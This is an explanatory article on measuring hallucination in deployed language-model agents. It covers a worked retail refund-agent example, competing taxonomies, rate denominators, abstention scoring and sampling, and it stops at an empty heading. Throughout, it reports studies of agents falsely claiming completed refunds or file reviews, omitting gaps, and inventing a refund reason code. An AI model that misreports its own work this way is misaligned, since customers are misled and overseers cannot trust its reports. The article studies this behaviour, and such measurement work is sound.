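# Measuring hallucination in deployed language-model agents, and testing whether fixes generalise

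## What counts as a hallucination when a language model acts as an agent?

In work on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that nothing in the model's input supports. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it meant a statement that the source document did not support, even if the statement was true. The word is now used loosely for getting facts wrong. These uses all concern text, but language models now also act as agents that search databases, edit files and move money on people's behalf. An agent can invent an order number and pass it to a payment system, or report that it has finished a job it never did.

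### An agent and its parts

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. For example, an invented online retailer uses an agent to run its support chat. All numbers given for this retailer are illustrative. The agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, fetch a policy and issue a refund.

The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and some arguments, such as the order number and amount for a refund. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the call, runs the refund function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes more text, and the loop continues until it writes a closing message to the customer. The harness also supplies the standing instructions, for instance that refunds above £100 need a supervisor's approval. The trajectory, also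 called a "trace" or "transcript", is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines most of the terms used in testing. A task is a single test case with criteria for success, such as a customer's request for a refund on a kettle that arrived nine days ago. A trial is one attempt at a task. Teams run several trials per task because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. A grader decides whether a trial passed, and may be code, a person or another model. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks run together. The guide adds that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. If a fault in the harness turns an error into a blank result before the model receives it, the team may see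 a false report and look for the cause in the wrong place.

The retailer's agent sometimes tells a customer, "Your refund has been issued," when the refund tool has returned an error. The team collects 200 such conversations, corrects them by hand and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the corrected versions. To find out whether this worked, the team first has to decide exactly what fault it was trying to fix.

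### The message and the outcome

Anthropic's guide defines "outcome" as the state of the environment at the end of a trial. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the retailer, the outcome is whether the refund exists.

A grader that reads only the agent's closing message will pass a false claim that a refund went through. If it reads only the database, it will fail that trial, but it will also fail one in which the agent truthfully told the customer that the refund did not go through. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent includes a database check of this kind, which requires the refund's status to be "processed". The check is useful, but it cannot distinguish a false report from an honest failure. To do that, someone has to read the message and the database separately and then compare them.

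An agent can report a failure as a success or a success as a failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a finished one inaccurately. If the support agent issues a refund and then tells the customer that it failed, the customer will ask again and may be refunded twice.

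Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents' closing messages disagreed with the actual outcomes in 9,876 public runs on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and code compares the final database with the correct one. The benchmark gives all 1,730 failed runs a score of zero. Advani sorted these failures by looking for word patterns such as "successfully" and "all set" in the closing messages. In 616 (36%), the agent claimed a completed action, which Advani calls false success. In 753, it admitted failure, handed over to a person or was still asking whether to proceed. The other 361 fitted neither description cleanly. The sorting method is crude, but it agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a 200-run check.

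False success made up 47% of the failures in retail, the domain closest to the refund agent, and 3% in telecom. The telecom share may be lower because a simulated user can check the state independently in those tasks, but Advani notes that isolating the cause would require more environments of that kind.

Coding agents also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and logged which files' contents reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study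 of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the failures involved an agent misreporting actions it had performed. These percentages have different denominators, so they should not be ranked against one another.

### What an agent can be unfaithful to

An agent hallucination is a statement or action that presents as fact something that the agent's instructions, history, tool results or the world do not support. The support agent can produce all four kinds.

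An agent can misstate its instructions, by telling a customer that it has authority to approve a £150 refund on its own. It can misstate its history, by saying "I've checked our policy and you qualify" in a run where it never called the policy tool. It can misstate a tool result, by giving the delivery date as 13 March when the lookup returned 3 March. It can also misstate the world, by promising that the money will show in the customer's bank account within the hour, when nothing in the conversation supports this and the bank doesn't work that way.

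The false refund message is usually a misstated tool result, because the tool returned an error and the agent reported a success. If the agent had never called the tool, the same message would instead be unfaithful to the agent's history.

An agent can also hallucinate in its actions. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, stresses that hallucinations can arise at any stage of an agent's work and go well beyond "linguistic errors". For example, if the refund tool requires a reason code and the customer has given no reason, the agent might fill in "arrived damaged". The call is valid, the refund goes through, and the closing message is true. But the retailer's records now contain a damage report the customer never made, and a grader who reads only what the customer sees will miss it.

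### Three taxonomies and one bad refund

Researchers have sorted agent hallucinations in several ways, and the schemes disagree about more than names.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinated actions in *MIRAGE-Bench* by what they are unfaithful to: the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observations of the environment. The definition above is close to theirs but also includes actions that are unfaithful to the world. To test a model, they freeze an agent's state just before a risky decision, ask the model for the next action, and have another model judge that one action against its context.

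*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies hallucinations by the stage at which the error arose. Its five categories are planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use, which it divides into fourteen subcategories. A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct answer. Annotators then look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the final answer right, and categorise the error at that step. Finding and categorising that error is difficult even when they know the correct answer. Before discussion, annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step.

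Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, built a dataset named Trajel from 225 runs of a system in which several agents monitor industrial equipment. It has five types:

- factual: a claim that the data contradict
- referential: a mention of an entity or earlier result that appears nowhere in the preceding steps
- logical: a conclusion that does not follow from its premises
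- procedural: skipping, reordering or fabricating a required step, or claiming to have completed a step that is absent from the record
- scope-based: an agent acting or making claims outside its assigned role

One run can carry several labels, and 48.7% of the hallucinated runs did.

Suppose that in a single run, the support agent looks up the order and fetches the policy. It then calls the refund tool with two digits of the order number swapped, gets the error "order not found", and writes, "Your refund has been issued."

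Under the MIRAGE-Bench scheme, the closing message counts as unfaithful to the environment observation because the error is the latest item in the model's input. If the customer had chatted for three more turns before asking about the money, the error would be part of the history, and the message would count as unfaithful to the history instead.

The AgentHallu scheme doesn't label the message separately. It labels the run by the earliest step whose correction would repair the result. Here that step is the refund call, so the annotator classes the run as tool use, subcategory "incorrect argument". If the tool had failed because of an outage, correcting the argument would not have produced a refund, and the annotator would need a different label. The closest are "factual reasoning" (a wrong inference from the context) and "summarize misalign" (a misstatement of the context in a summary), but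 neither fits a false report of finished work very well.

Under the Trajel scheme, the swapped number is a referential hallucination, and the closing message is both procedural and factual. Badave and colleagues reproduce a run with nearly the same form, in which a tool for detecting anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the summarising agent told the user that there were anomalies. That run received both the procedural and factual labels.

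*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safety-relevant failures, uses a fourth scheme. It classes an agent's mistakes about the status of its own tool calls as "state" errors and its mistakes about outside facts as "factual" errors. Reporting an email as sent when the email tool failed is a state error, while making up an address after a failed lookup is a factual error. A retailer could therefore cut its "factual" hallucinations to zero under this scheme without reducing the refund fault.

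The schemes also differ on smaller cases, including on whether a hallucination occurred at all. The entries below apply the published definitions to the support agent.

| What the support agent does | MIRAGE-Bench | AgentHallu | Trajel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the same policy twice for no reason | Unfaithful to history: it repeats a completed step | Tool use (unnecessary tool), but only if the final answer is wrong | None: repetition alone does not count |
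| Acts on a customer's false claim that the parcel came broken, with no tool result to contradict it | None: the action fits its context | Human interaction, if the final answer is wrong | None: the claim has support in the conversation |
| Says truthfully that the refund failed | None | Outside the dataset, which omits non-deceptive failures | None: it reports a limitation |
| Refunds a real order that belongs to another customer | Unfaithful to history: the number conflicts with the earlier lookup | Tool use (incorrect argument) | Referential or scope-based |

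The last entry is unsettled because Badave and colleagues define two of their types differently in the main text and in the prompt for their model judge. In the main text, "referential" covers anything absent from the earlier steps, and "scope" means that an agent stepped outside its role. In the prompt, "referential" covers things that do not exist, and "scope" means answering a different question or changing the target of the task. The other customer's order exists but is absent from the earlier steps, so the case is referential under the main text's definitions and scope-based under the prompt's.

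The choice of scheme affects whether the retailer's fixes appear to work. If the team adds a check that catches swapped digits, the AgentHallu count of incorrect arguments falls and the fix looks like a success, but the agent still tends to report success after an error, such as in an outage. AgentHallu labels suit an engineer who wants to know which step to repair, although the best of the thirteen models that Liu, Yang and colleagues tried found that step in only 41.1% of hallucinated runs. To count false statements to customers, a team does better to record what each statement contradicts, as in MIRAGE-Bench, and to allow more than one label per run, as in Trajel.

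### Where hallucination stops

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, because an agent can also go wrong through poor planning or ignorance of the software, without misperceiving anything. Liu, Gangal and colleagues separate hallucinations from other errors by whether the agent's beliefs are correct. If they are, a bad action is a planning error, and ignoring the goal is an instruction-following error. So if the support agent correctly believes that a refund is allowed but offers store credit instead, it has made a bad choice but has not hallucinated.

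The £150 refund is the hard case. If the agent pays it and falsely says that a supervisor approved, it has hallucinated. If it simply pays, it has broken a rule but has not hallucinated under the definition used here, because it presented nothing false as fact. Zhang and colleagues would count this as a hallucination, since their instruction category includes actions that overstep the task's constraints. The classification of wrong tool arguments is also disputed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent limitations, groups wrong parameters under tool-invocation errors and does not mention hallucination in the cluster's name.

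Evaluators need to decide in advance how to treat outdated sources. Suppose the policy tool returns last year's page, which allows 60 days for returns, and the agent repeats that figure when the current limit is 30. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that we can't determine whether this is a hallucination until the evaluator specifies a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). The agent's statement is false and counts as a hallucination if the current policy is the reference, but not if the retrieved page is the authority.

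The retailer should log this as a source fault, separately from the agent's hallucinations. The customer is still misinformed, but the policy database is what needs fixing, and training the model to distrust its tools could do harm. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent is more at fault. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged success response, and declared the run finished without checking the order's status. Its report matched the tool result but was factually wrong. This failure to verify is closer to a planning error than to a hallucination.

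There is also a real disagreement about claims that have no support but might be true. For Liu, Gangal and colleagues, an output $y$ to an input $x$ is a hallucination if and only if it contains some claim $c$ with

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false},$$

where $T$ assigns true, false or unknown to each claim, given the reference world $W$ and the conflict policy $P$. Unknown claims do not count. Badave and colleagues ask for more. On their definition, whatever an agent generates at a given step is a hallucination if it fails to be consistent with even one of three things: the evidence so far, the task specification or the agent's role. They define "consistent" strictly: the evidence must contain or entail every claim.

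If the kettle really did arrive damaged, the invented reason code passes the first test but fails the second. The second test seems right for an agent that writes to financial records, because the same process produces both inventions that happen to be true and false ones, though it requires more judgement from annotators. Yang and colleagues also count unsupported claims, but they separate them from claims that the records contradict and caution that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

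A log of messages and tool calls cannot establish that an agent deceived anyone. To deceive, in the ordinary sense, is to say what one believes is false in order to mislead, and the log shows neither the belief nor the aim. Smyth and colleagues therefore test whether the final response conflicts with the agent's own records, without inferring intent. They distinguish such overclaiming from hallucination because researchers judge hallucination against the input or world knowledge. But an agent's tool records are part of its input, so on the definition used here an explicit overclaim is a hallucination about the agent's own history. Failing to mention a gap is not a hallucination, even if it misleads, because the agent has asserted nothing about it.

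Some evidence narrows the possible explanations for false claims of completion but does not establish which is right. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents operated robots, and 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. The researchers then gave a fresh model judge only the final camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false, so in most of these cases the agent had already received evidence of its failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents, which move about and handle objects, found false reports of success even in runs that had made no progress. It concludes that the model may have misjudged the state of the task or may treat a success report as the default way to exit, and that the test cannot distinguish between the two.

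Liu, Gangal and colleagues want to exclude what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. But their formal test uses only the model's output, so it cannot exclude these errors.

Most measurements count false reports without identifying their cause. The retailer can use such a count to estimate how often the model tells customers about refunds that do not exist, but not to predict what the model will learn from the 200 corrected conversations. If the model misreads the refund tool's error message, it might learn to read that one message. If it tends to end conversations with good news whatever happened, training would have to remove that tendency. The team cannot tell from the closing message which problem the model has.

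## What should be counted to get a hallucination rate?

A hallucination rate is a fraction, so a team has to choose what to count in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the retailer has people check all 1,000 conversations from one week of logs. (Most teams can only check a sample, and checkers make mistakes, but this example sets both problems aside for now.) The agent sent 6,000 messages containing 18,000 checkable claims and made 4,000 tool calls. In 50 conversations the refund tool returned an error, and in 20 of those the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through. The checkers also found other faults, such as wrong delivery dates and invented reason codes.

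| Unit | Formula | The retailer's week (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | hallucinated claims ÷ all checkable claims | 90 ÷ 18,000 = 0.5% |
| Response | messages with at least one hallucinated claim ÷ all messages | 72 ÷ 6,000 = 1.2% |
| Tool call | hallucinated calls ÷ all calls | 24 ÷ 4,000 = 0.6% |
| Trajectory | conversations with at least one hallucinated claim or call ÷ all conversations | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
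| Opportunity | conversations with a false refund report after a tool error ÷ conversations with a tool error | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |

All five figures are correct, and the largest is eighty times the smallest.

The per-claim rate is the easiest to lower without misleading fewer customers. If an agent starts repeating the order details in every message, it adds true claims to the denominator, so its rate falls even though it misleads as many customers as before. The rate also depends on how the checkers split sentences, since "Your £40 refund for the kettle went through today" could count as one claim or four.

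Changing the unit can even change which model looks better. In a 2025 chart of factual errors in ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, gave both the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. By claim, its o3 model was marginally ahead of GPT-4o, at 12.7% against 12.9%. By response it was behind, at 22.0% against 20.6%. (The response figure leaves out minor errors, so the measures differ in severity as well as in unit.)

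The per-opportunity rate separates the agent's behaviour from the conditions it works in. For the refund fault,

$$P(\text{false report}) = P(\text{tool error}) \times P(\text{false report} \mid \text{tool error}),$$

which here is 5% × 40%, or 2% of conversations. If the payment provider has a bad week and errors double, 4% of conversations will contain a false refund report, though the agent is no worse. If engineers make the refund tool more reliable, the figure falls and the agent is no better. The 2% tells the retailer how many customers it is misleading. The 40% is the one to watch when the team fine-tunes the model, because that is the tendency the training is meant to change.

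Someone still has to decide what counts as an opportunity to hallucinate. Counting only runs with a tool error leaves out runs where the agent announced a refund without calling the tool. The retailer could use a wider denominator, such as every conversation where a customer asked for a refund and the database has no record of one.

Developers can also deliberately create opportunities for a model to hallucinate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The rate is the share of runs in which the model does not acknowledge this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. Search is unavailable in every run, so the rate measures how the models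 behave in that situation but not how often users encounter it.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each tool call has a 1% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. The chance that ten calls are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one hallucination is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

If each of an agent's $n$ calls has an independent chance $p$ of containing an error, the chance that the trajectory contains at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance is 39.5% for fifty calls. An agent that does longer jobs will therefore have a higher per-trajectory rate than one that does short jobs, even if both are equally reliable at every step.

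The formula fails when errors are not independent. If 1,000 trajectories of ten calls each contain 100 bad calls, the per-call rate is 1%. The per-trajectory rate is 10% if every bad call falls in a different trajectory, but only 1% if the bad calls make up all the calls in ten trajectories. From a per-call rate of $p$, we can therefore conclude only that the per-trajectory rate lies between $p$ and $np$. A team that wants the per-trajectory rate has to count the trajectories that contain an error.

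Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, did both counts for coding agents. They treat a tool call as hallucinated if it takes for granted something about the environment that is false at that moment. If $\phi(a)$ is the set of conditions that an action $a$ assumes, and $\psi(p,s)$ checks whether condition $p$ holds in the current state $s$, then the violated conditions are

$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\},$$

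and the call is hallucinated if this set has anything in it. In one of their examples, the agent tries to import `env` from a module that offers only `Env`.

One study started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on real software issues, and kept at most one failed and one resolved run per issue. Fixed rules picked out calls that crashed or that the harness rejected. Two annotators then inspected the state of the files before each call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated, and 1,931 of 4,398 runs (43.9%) contained at least one hallucinated call.

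If errors were independent, far more runs would have contained a hallucinated call. Failed runs averaged about 30 calls and resolved runs about 16. At each group's per-call rate, and treating every run as average in length, independence predicts that about 92% of failed runs and 64% of resolved runs would contain a hallucinated call. Shan and colleagues found 46.6% and 32.3%. The errors cluster, averaging 5.3 per affected failed run and 3.1 per affected resolved run. One wrong belief about where a file is may spoil several calls in a row, or some codebases may be harder throughout. The counts alone don't distinguish these explanations.

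Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of resolved runs. They probably make some runs fail, but failed runs are also nearly twice as long and so have more chances to include one. Per call, the gap is much smaller, at 8.2% against 6.2%. The overall rate of 43.9% also depends on the mix of runs, since four-fifths of those in the study had failed. With equal numbers of failed and resolved runs, it would have been about 39%.

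Task success also cannot stand in for a hallucination rate, because almost a third of the resolved runs contained a hallucinated call. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 49,000 samples, hallucination scores correlated only weakly (about 0.21) with scores for achieving the user's goal.

Bunching also affects which fault a team would fix first. In the StateMirror data, calls that broke the tool's required format made up 12.7% of the hallucinated calls but appeared in only 101 trajectories, about twelve calls in each. Commands that pointed at a missing file or folder made up 7.2% of the calls but appeared in 249 trajectories. A team that counted trajectories instead of calls would therefore fix the missing-file errors before the format errors.

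One remedy is to count linked errors once. To measure how many steps recovery takes, Shan and colleagues group a hallucinated call and the later attempts to get past it into one "episode". Recovered episodes took a median of three steps. Under the grading instructions in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the grader finds the earliest hallucinated turn and marks those that follow from it as propagation. If the support agent falsely says that a refund went through and repeats the claim in three later messages, the retailer can record one root error and three propagated ones, and report only the root error.

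The StateMirror figures cover only calls that visibly failed. If the support agent swaps two digits in an order number, this method would catch the mistake when the new number doesn't exist, but would miss the worse case, in which the number belongs to another customer and the refund goes through.

### Wrong cells and wrong tables

An agent can also receive correct data and introduce errors when passing it on. Hoang (2026), in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, measured this in a deployed travel agent. To isolate the copying step, Hoang gave the model a list of flights the tools had already found and a fixed instruction to present it, without the customer's question. The correct values came from saved responses of real flight-search services. Hoang ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials. In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a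 formatted table, as structured data, or as structured data under a schema enforced by the model's interface. In the fourth, the software sent the rows directly to the user's screen without the model retyping them.

When the model wrote the output, it corrupted 11–13% of cells, with wrong times, shortened names or missing rows, and the three formats were indistinguishable on average. They differed on the largest results, where some output silently lost rows, some broke off at a streaming limit, and only the schema format avoided both problems, at 1.5 times the latency. The bypass necessarily scored 100%, because no model handled the values, and it was 3.8 times faster than the formatted table. These results don't measure how often the agent gets a whole request right, because the model never had to interpret one.

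Hoang's follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), comes closer to that. Hoang ran 24 multi-turn dialogues on the same company's system (Hoang works there). When the model rewrote the table at each turn, 82.7% of fields were correct, but only 45.7% of the 339 scored turns were fully correct. A turn scored zero if it had the wrong number of rows, however accurate the rows were. This rule is strict, but a traveller can't book an available flight that the table leaves out. In one case, the model showed 55 of 74 flights, all real. When next asked for the afternoon departures, it returned 45, although there were only 11. A checker who verified only the displayed rows would have found little wrong with either table.

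These failures were not independent either. After a failed turn, the next one failed 71.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a clean turn. Hoang had planned to test whether errors built up over a dialogue faster than $1-(1-p)^n$ predicts, but 56.9% of first turns failed. At that rate, the formula predicts errors in 92% of dialogues by the third turn, so a faster build-up would be very hard to detect. Table size mattered much more than the number of turns. In a controlled test on six routes, accuracy fell from 83% with five rows to 6% with a hundred. An average over all turns therefore depends on how many large tables the tester included, and another company would need the rates broken down by table size to predict its own rate.

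### Scoring "I don't know"

An agent that isn't sure can abstain by saying "I don't know" or declining to act instead of guessing. The support agent, for example, could tell the customer that it can't confirm the refund and hand the conversation to a person. Suppose that in the retailer's 50 conversations with a tool error, the agent falsely reported a refund in 20, truthfully reported the failure in 18, and handed over without saying either way in 12. The false-report rate is 40% if the team keeps the handovers in the denominator and 53% if it drops them. If a grader wrongly treats every handover as a failure, the agent's failure rate is 64%, and the team may train the agent not to hand over even when that is the right thing to do.

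Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks make this last mistake. The usual scheme gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

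They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.5 an error costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. (For 0.75 the formula gives three, though the paper prints two.) Testers could then vary the threshold and see whether the model becomes more cautious as errors become more expensive.

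OpenAI's summary of the paper (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The same results also yield three different hallucination rates:

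| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The argument is sound, but it only shows what a model would do if it were maximising its score. It doesn't measure how much real hallucination comes from benchmarks, and OpenAI grants in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Someone also has to pick the threshold. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies too much between uses, so they settle for openly stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a small slip counts the same as a serious one and a model can also signal doubt by hedging or asking a question.

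A model asked for a stranger's birthday has to guess or abstain, but the support agent isn't guessing, because the refund tool's error message is already in its input. A penalty for overconfidence may therefore miss the fault. Scoring still matters, because a check of the database alone gives the agent no credit for reporting the error, and a check of the message alone gives it a higher score for falsely saying the refund succeeded.

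Some of the main scoreboards have started to count abstention since Kalai and colleagues wrote. According to machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the firm's knowledge benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it.

That benchmark is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is

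$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}},$$

so correct answers do not enter into it at all. It is meant to show how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The lowest current rates belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In an older snapshot from Artificial Analysis, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, led with 1%. A model can get a low rate by knowing very little and saying so nearly every time.

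The opposite can happen to a model that knows a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores refusals, so these figures imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the roughly 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Learning can even raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of those 40, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 50%.

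Like the retailer's 40%, this is a rate per opportunity. But while the support agent's opportunities depend on when the refund tool returns an error, the questions counted in a model's AA-Omniscience rate depend on what that model knows. Two models' rates can therefore be based on quite different sets of questions. The rate is still useful for finding out whether a model bluffs, but it should be reported alongside accuracy. Wrong answers as a share of all questions is the better measure of how often users will get a wrong answer.

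### A published rate that moved

In September 2026, the hallucination rates in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, changed and then changed back within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a report for *Fortune*, traced the post's "Internal hallucination benchmark" line through archived copies of the page. On the afternoon of 3 September, the line showed a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%. When Forlini's article appeared the next evening, they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. The temporary figures made Sol's rate nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times.

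OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that its changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate. This is plausible, and Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at another company, said that late changes before a launch are common. But a few percentage points is as large as the rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. That number matters because the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about four answers on a 200-item test, which could be noise, but 220 answers on a 10,000-item test, which noise would not adequately explain.

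It is unclear what the benchmark counts. The post lists it under alignment and elsewhere mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation", on which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. The post also says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities in one evaluation, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. The 4.2% may therefore be a rate of false claims about what the model can do, and have little to do with wrong dates or invented citations, but this is an inference from matching numbers. A footnote says scores are "the maximum at any effort", which could mean either the best or the worst result, since lower is better on this measure.

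The system card's "Hallucinations" section reports a separate test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test counts responses with any error and checks whether the model repeats the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these hard cases should produce much higher rates than ordinary use. Neither test measures how often Astra's ordinary answers contain hallucinations.

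### What to publish with the number

A reader can interpret a rate only if it comes with its unit, its denominator, its treatment of abstention, the settings of the test and the number of items. The retailer could fit all of this into a short note:

> The refund tool returned an error in 50 of 1,000 conversations from one week. In 20 of those 50 (40%), the agent told the customer at least once that the refund had gone through. It reported the failure in 18 and handed over to a person in 12, and we count both as correct. The model version, instructions, tools and reasoning effort were those in live use and did not change during the week. Two people read all 50 conversations.

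The raw counts let readers recompute the rate if they would treat the handovers differently. The settings matter because a test at higher reasoning effort, or with a different harness, measures a different agent from the one customers use. The number of items reported has to be the denominator, which is 50 here, not 1,000. Each conversation moves the rate by two points, so if the retrained agent scores 36% on another 50 errors, the improvement amounts to only two conversations.

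## How can the rate in live use be estimated from a sample?

The retailer's checkers read every conversation from one week. Teams that can read only a sample have to estimate the rate in the rest, and their estimate depends heavily on how they choose the sample. They can draw conversations at random from the logs, read the ones that customers flagged, or write scenarios meant to make the agent fail. Flagged conversations and written scenarios give checkers far more failures to study per hour of reading, but only a random sample contains failures at roughly the rate customers meet them.

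### Weighting a mixed sample

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations in a busy month, and customers flag 200 of them (2%) with a "report a problem" button. Of the flagged conversations, 30% contain a hallucination, here a false refund report, against 2% of the rest (illustrative numbers). The overall rate is each group's rate multiplied by its share of the traffic, added together:

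$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0256.$$

The rate is 2.56%, or 256 conversations. Customers flagged only 60 of these, leaving 196, about three quarters, unflagged. If the team read only the flagged conversations, its estimate of the rate would be nearly twelve times too high, and it would still miss most of the customers its agent had misled.

Customers can only flag errors they notice. A customer wrongly told that a refund went through has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, and no customer sees an invented reason code. The number of flags can also change when the agent doesn't, for instance if the retailer makes the flag button larger.

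To learn the 2%, the team has to read unflagged conversations. Say it has time for 1,000 conversations, and reads all 200 flagged ones and 800 drawn at random from the other 9,800. It should find about 60 false reports among the flagged conversations and 16 among the unflagged. Dividing 76 by 1,000 gives 7.6%, three times the true rate, because flagged conversations make up a fifth of the sample but only a fiftieth of the traffic. To correct for this, the team counts each conversation for as many as it represents. A flagged one counts once and an unflagged one 12.25 times (9,800 ÷ 800), so the estimate is 60 + 16 × 12.25 = 256 conversations. In general, if group $g$ holds $N_g$ of the $N$ conversations, and checkers read $n_g$ of them and find $k_g$ with a hallucination, the estimated rate is

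$$\hat{p} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} \cdot \frac{k_g}{n_g}.$$

Reading every flagged conversation makes this estimate barely more precise, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is about half a percentage point, much the same as for 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole month. However, the team ends up with about 76 false reports to study instead of 26.

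The team would do better to group conversations by something in the logs that predicts the fault. Suppose the refund tool returned an error in 600 of the 10,000 conversations, and those 600 contain 240 of the 256 false reports. If the team reads all 600 and a random 400 of the rest, the standard error falls to about 0.2 percentage points. The 400 will probably contain one false report or none, and each one found counts for 23.5 conversations. Reading them is still worthwhile, because skipping a group means assuming its rate is zero.

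Rare faults need large samples however the team groups them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that with 100,000 replies, a fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if its true rate is about 3 in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, the retailer would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a thousand.

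### Selected cases in the GPT-6 Astra system card

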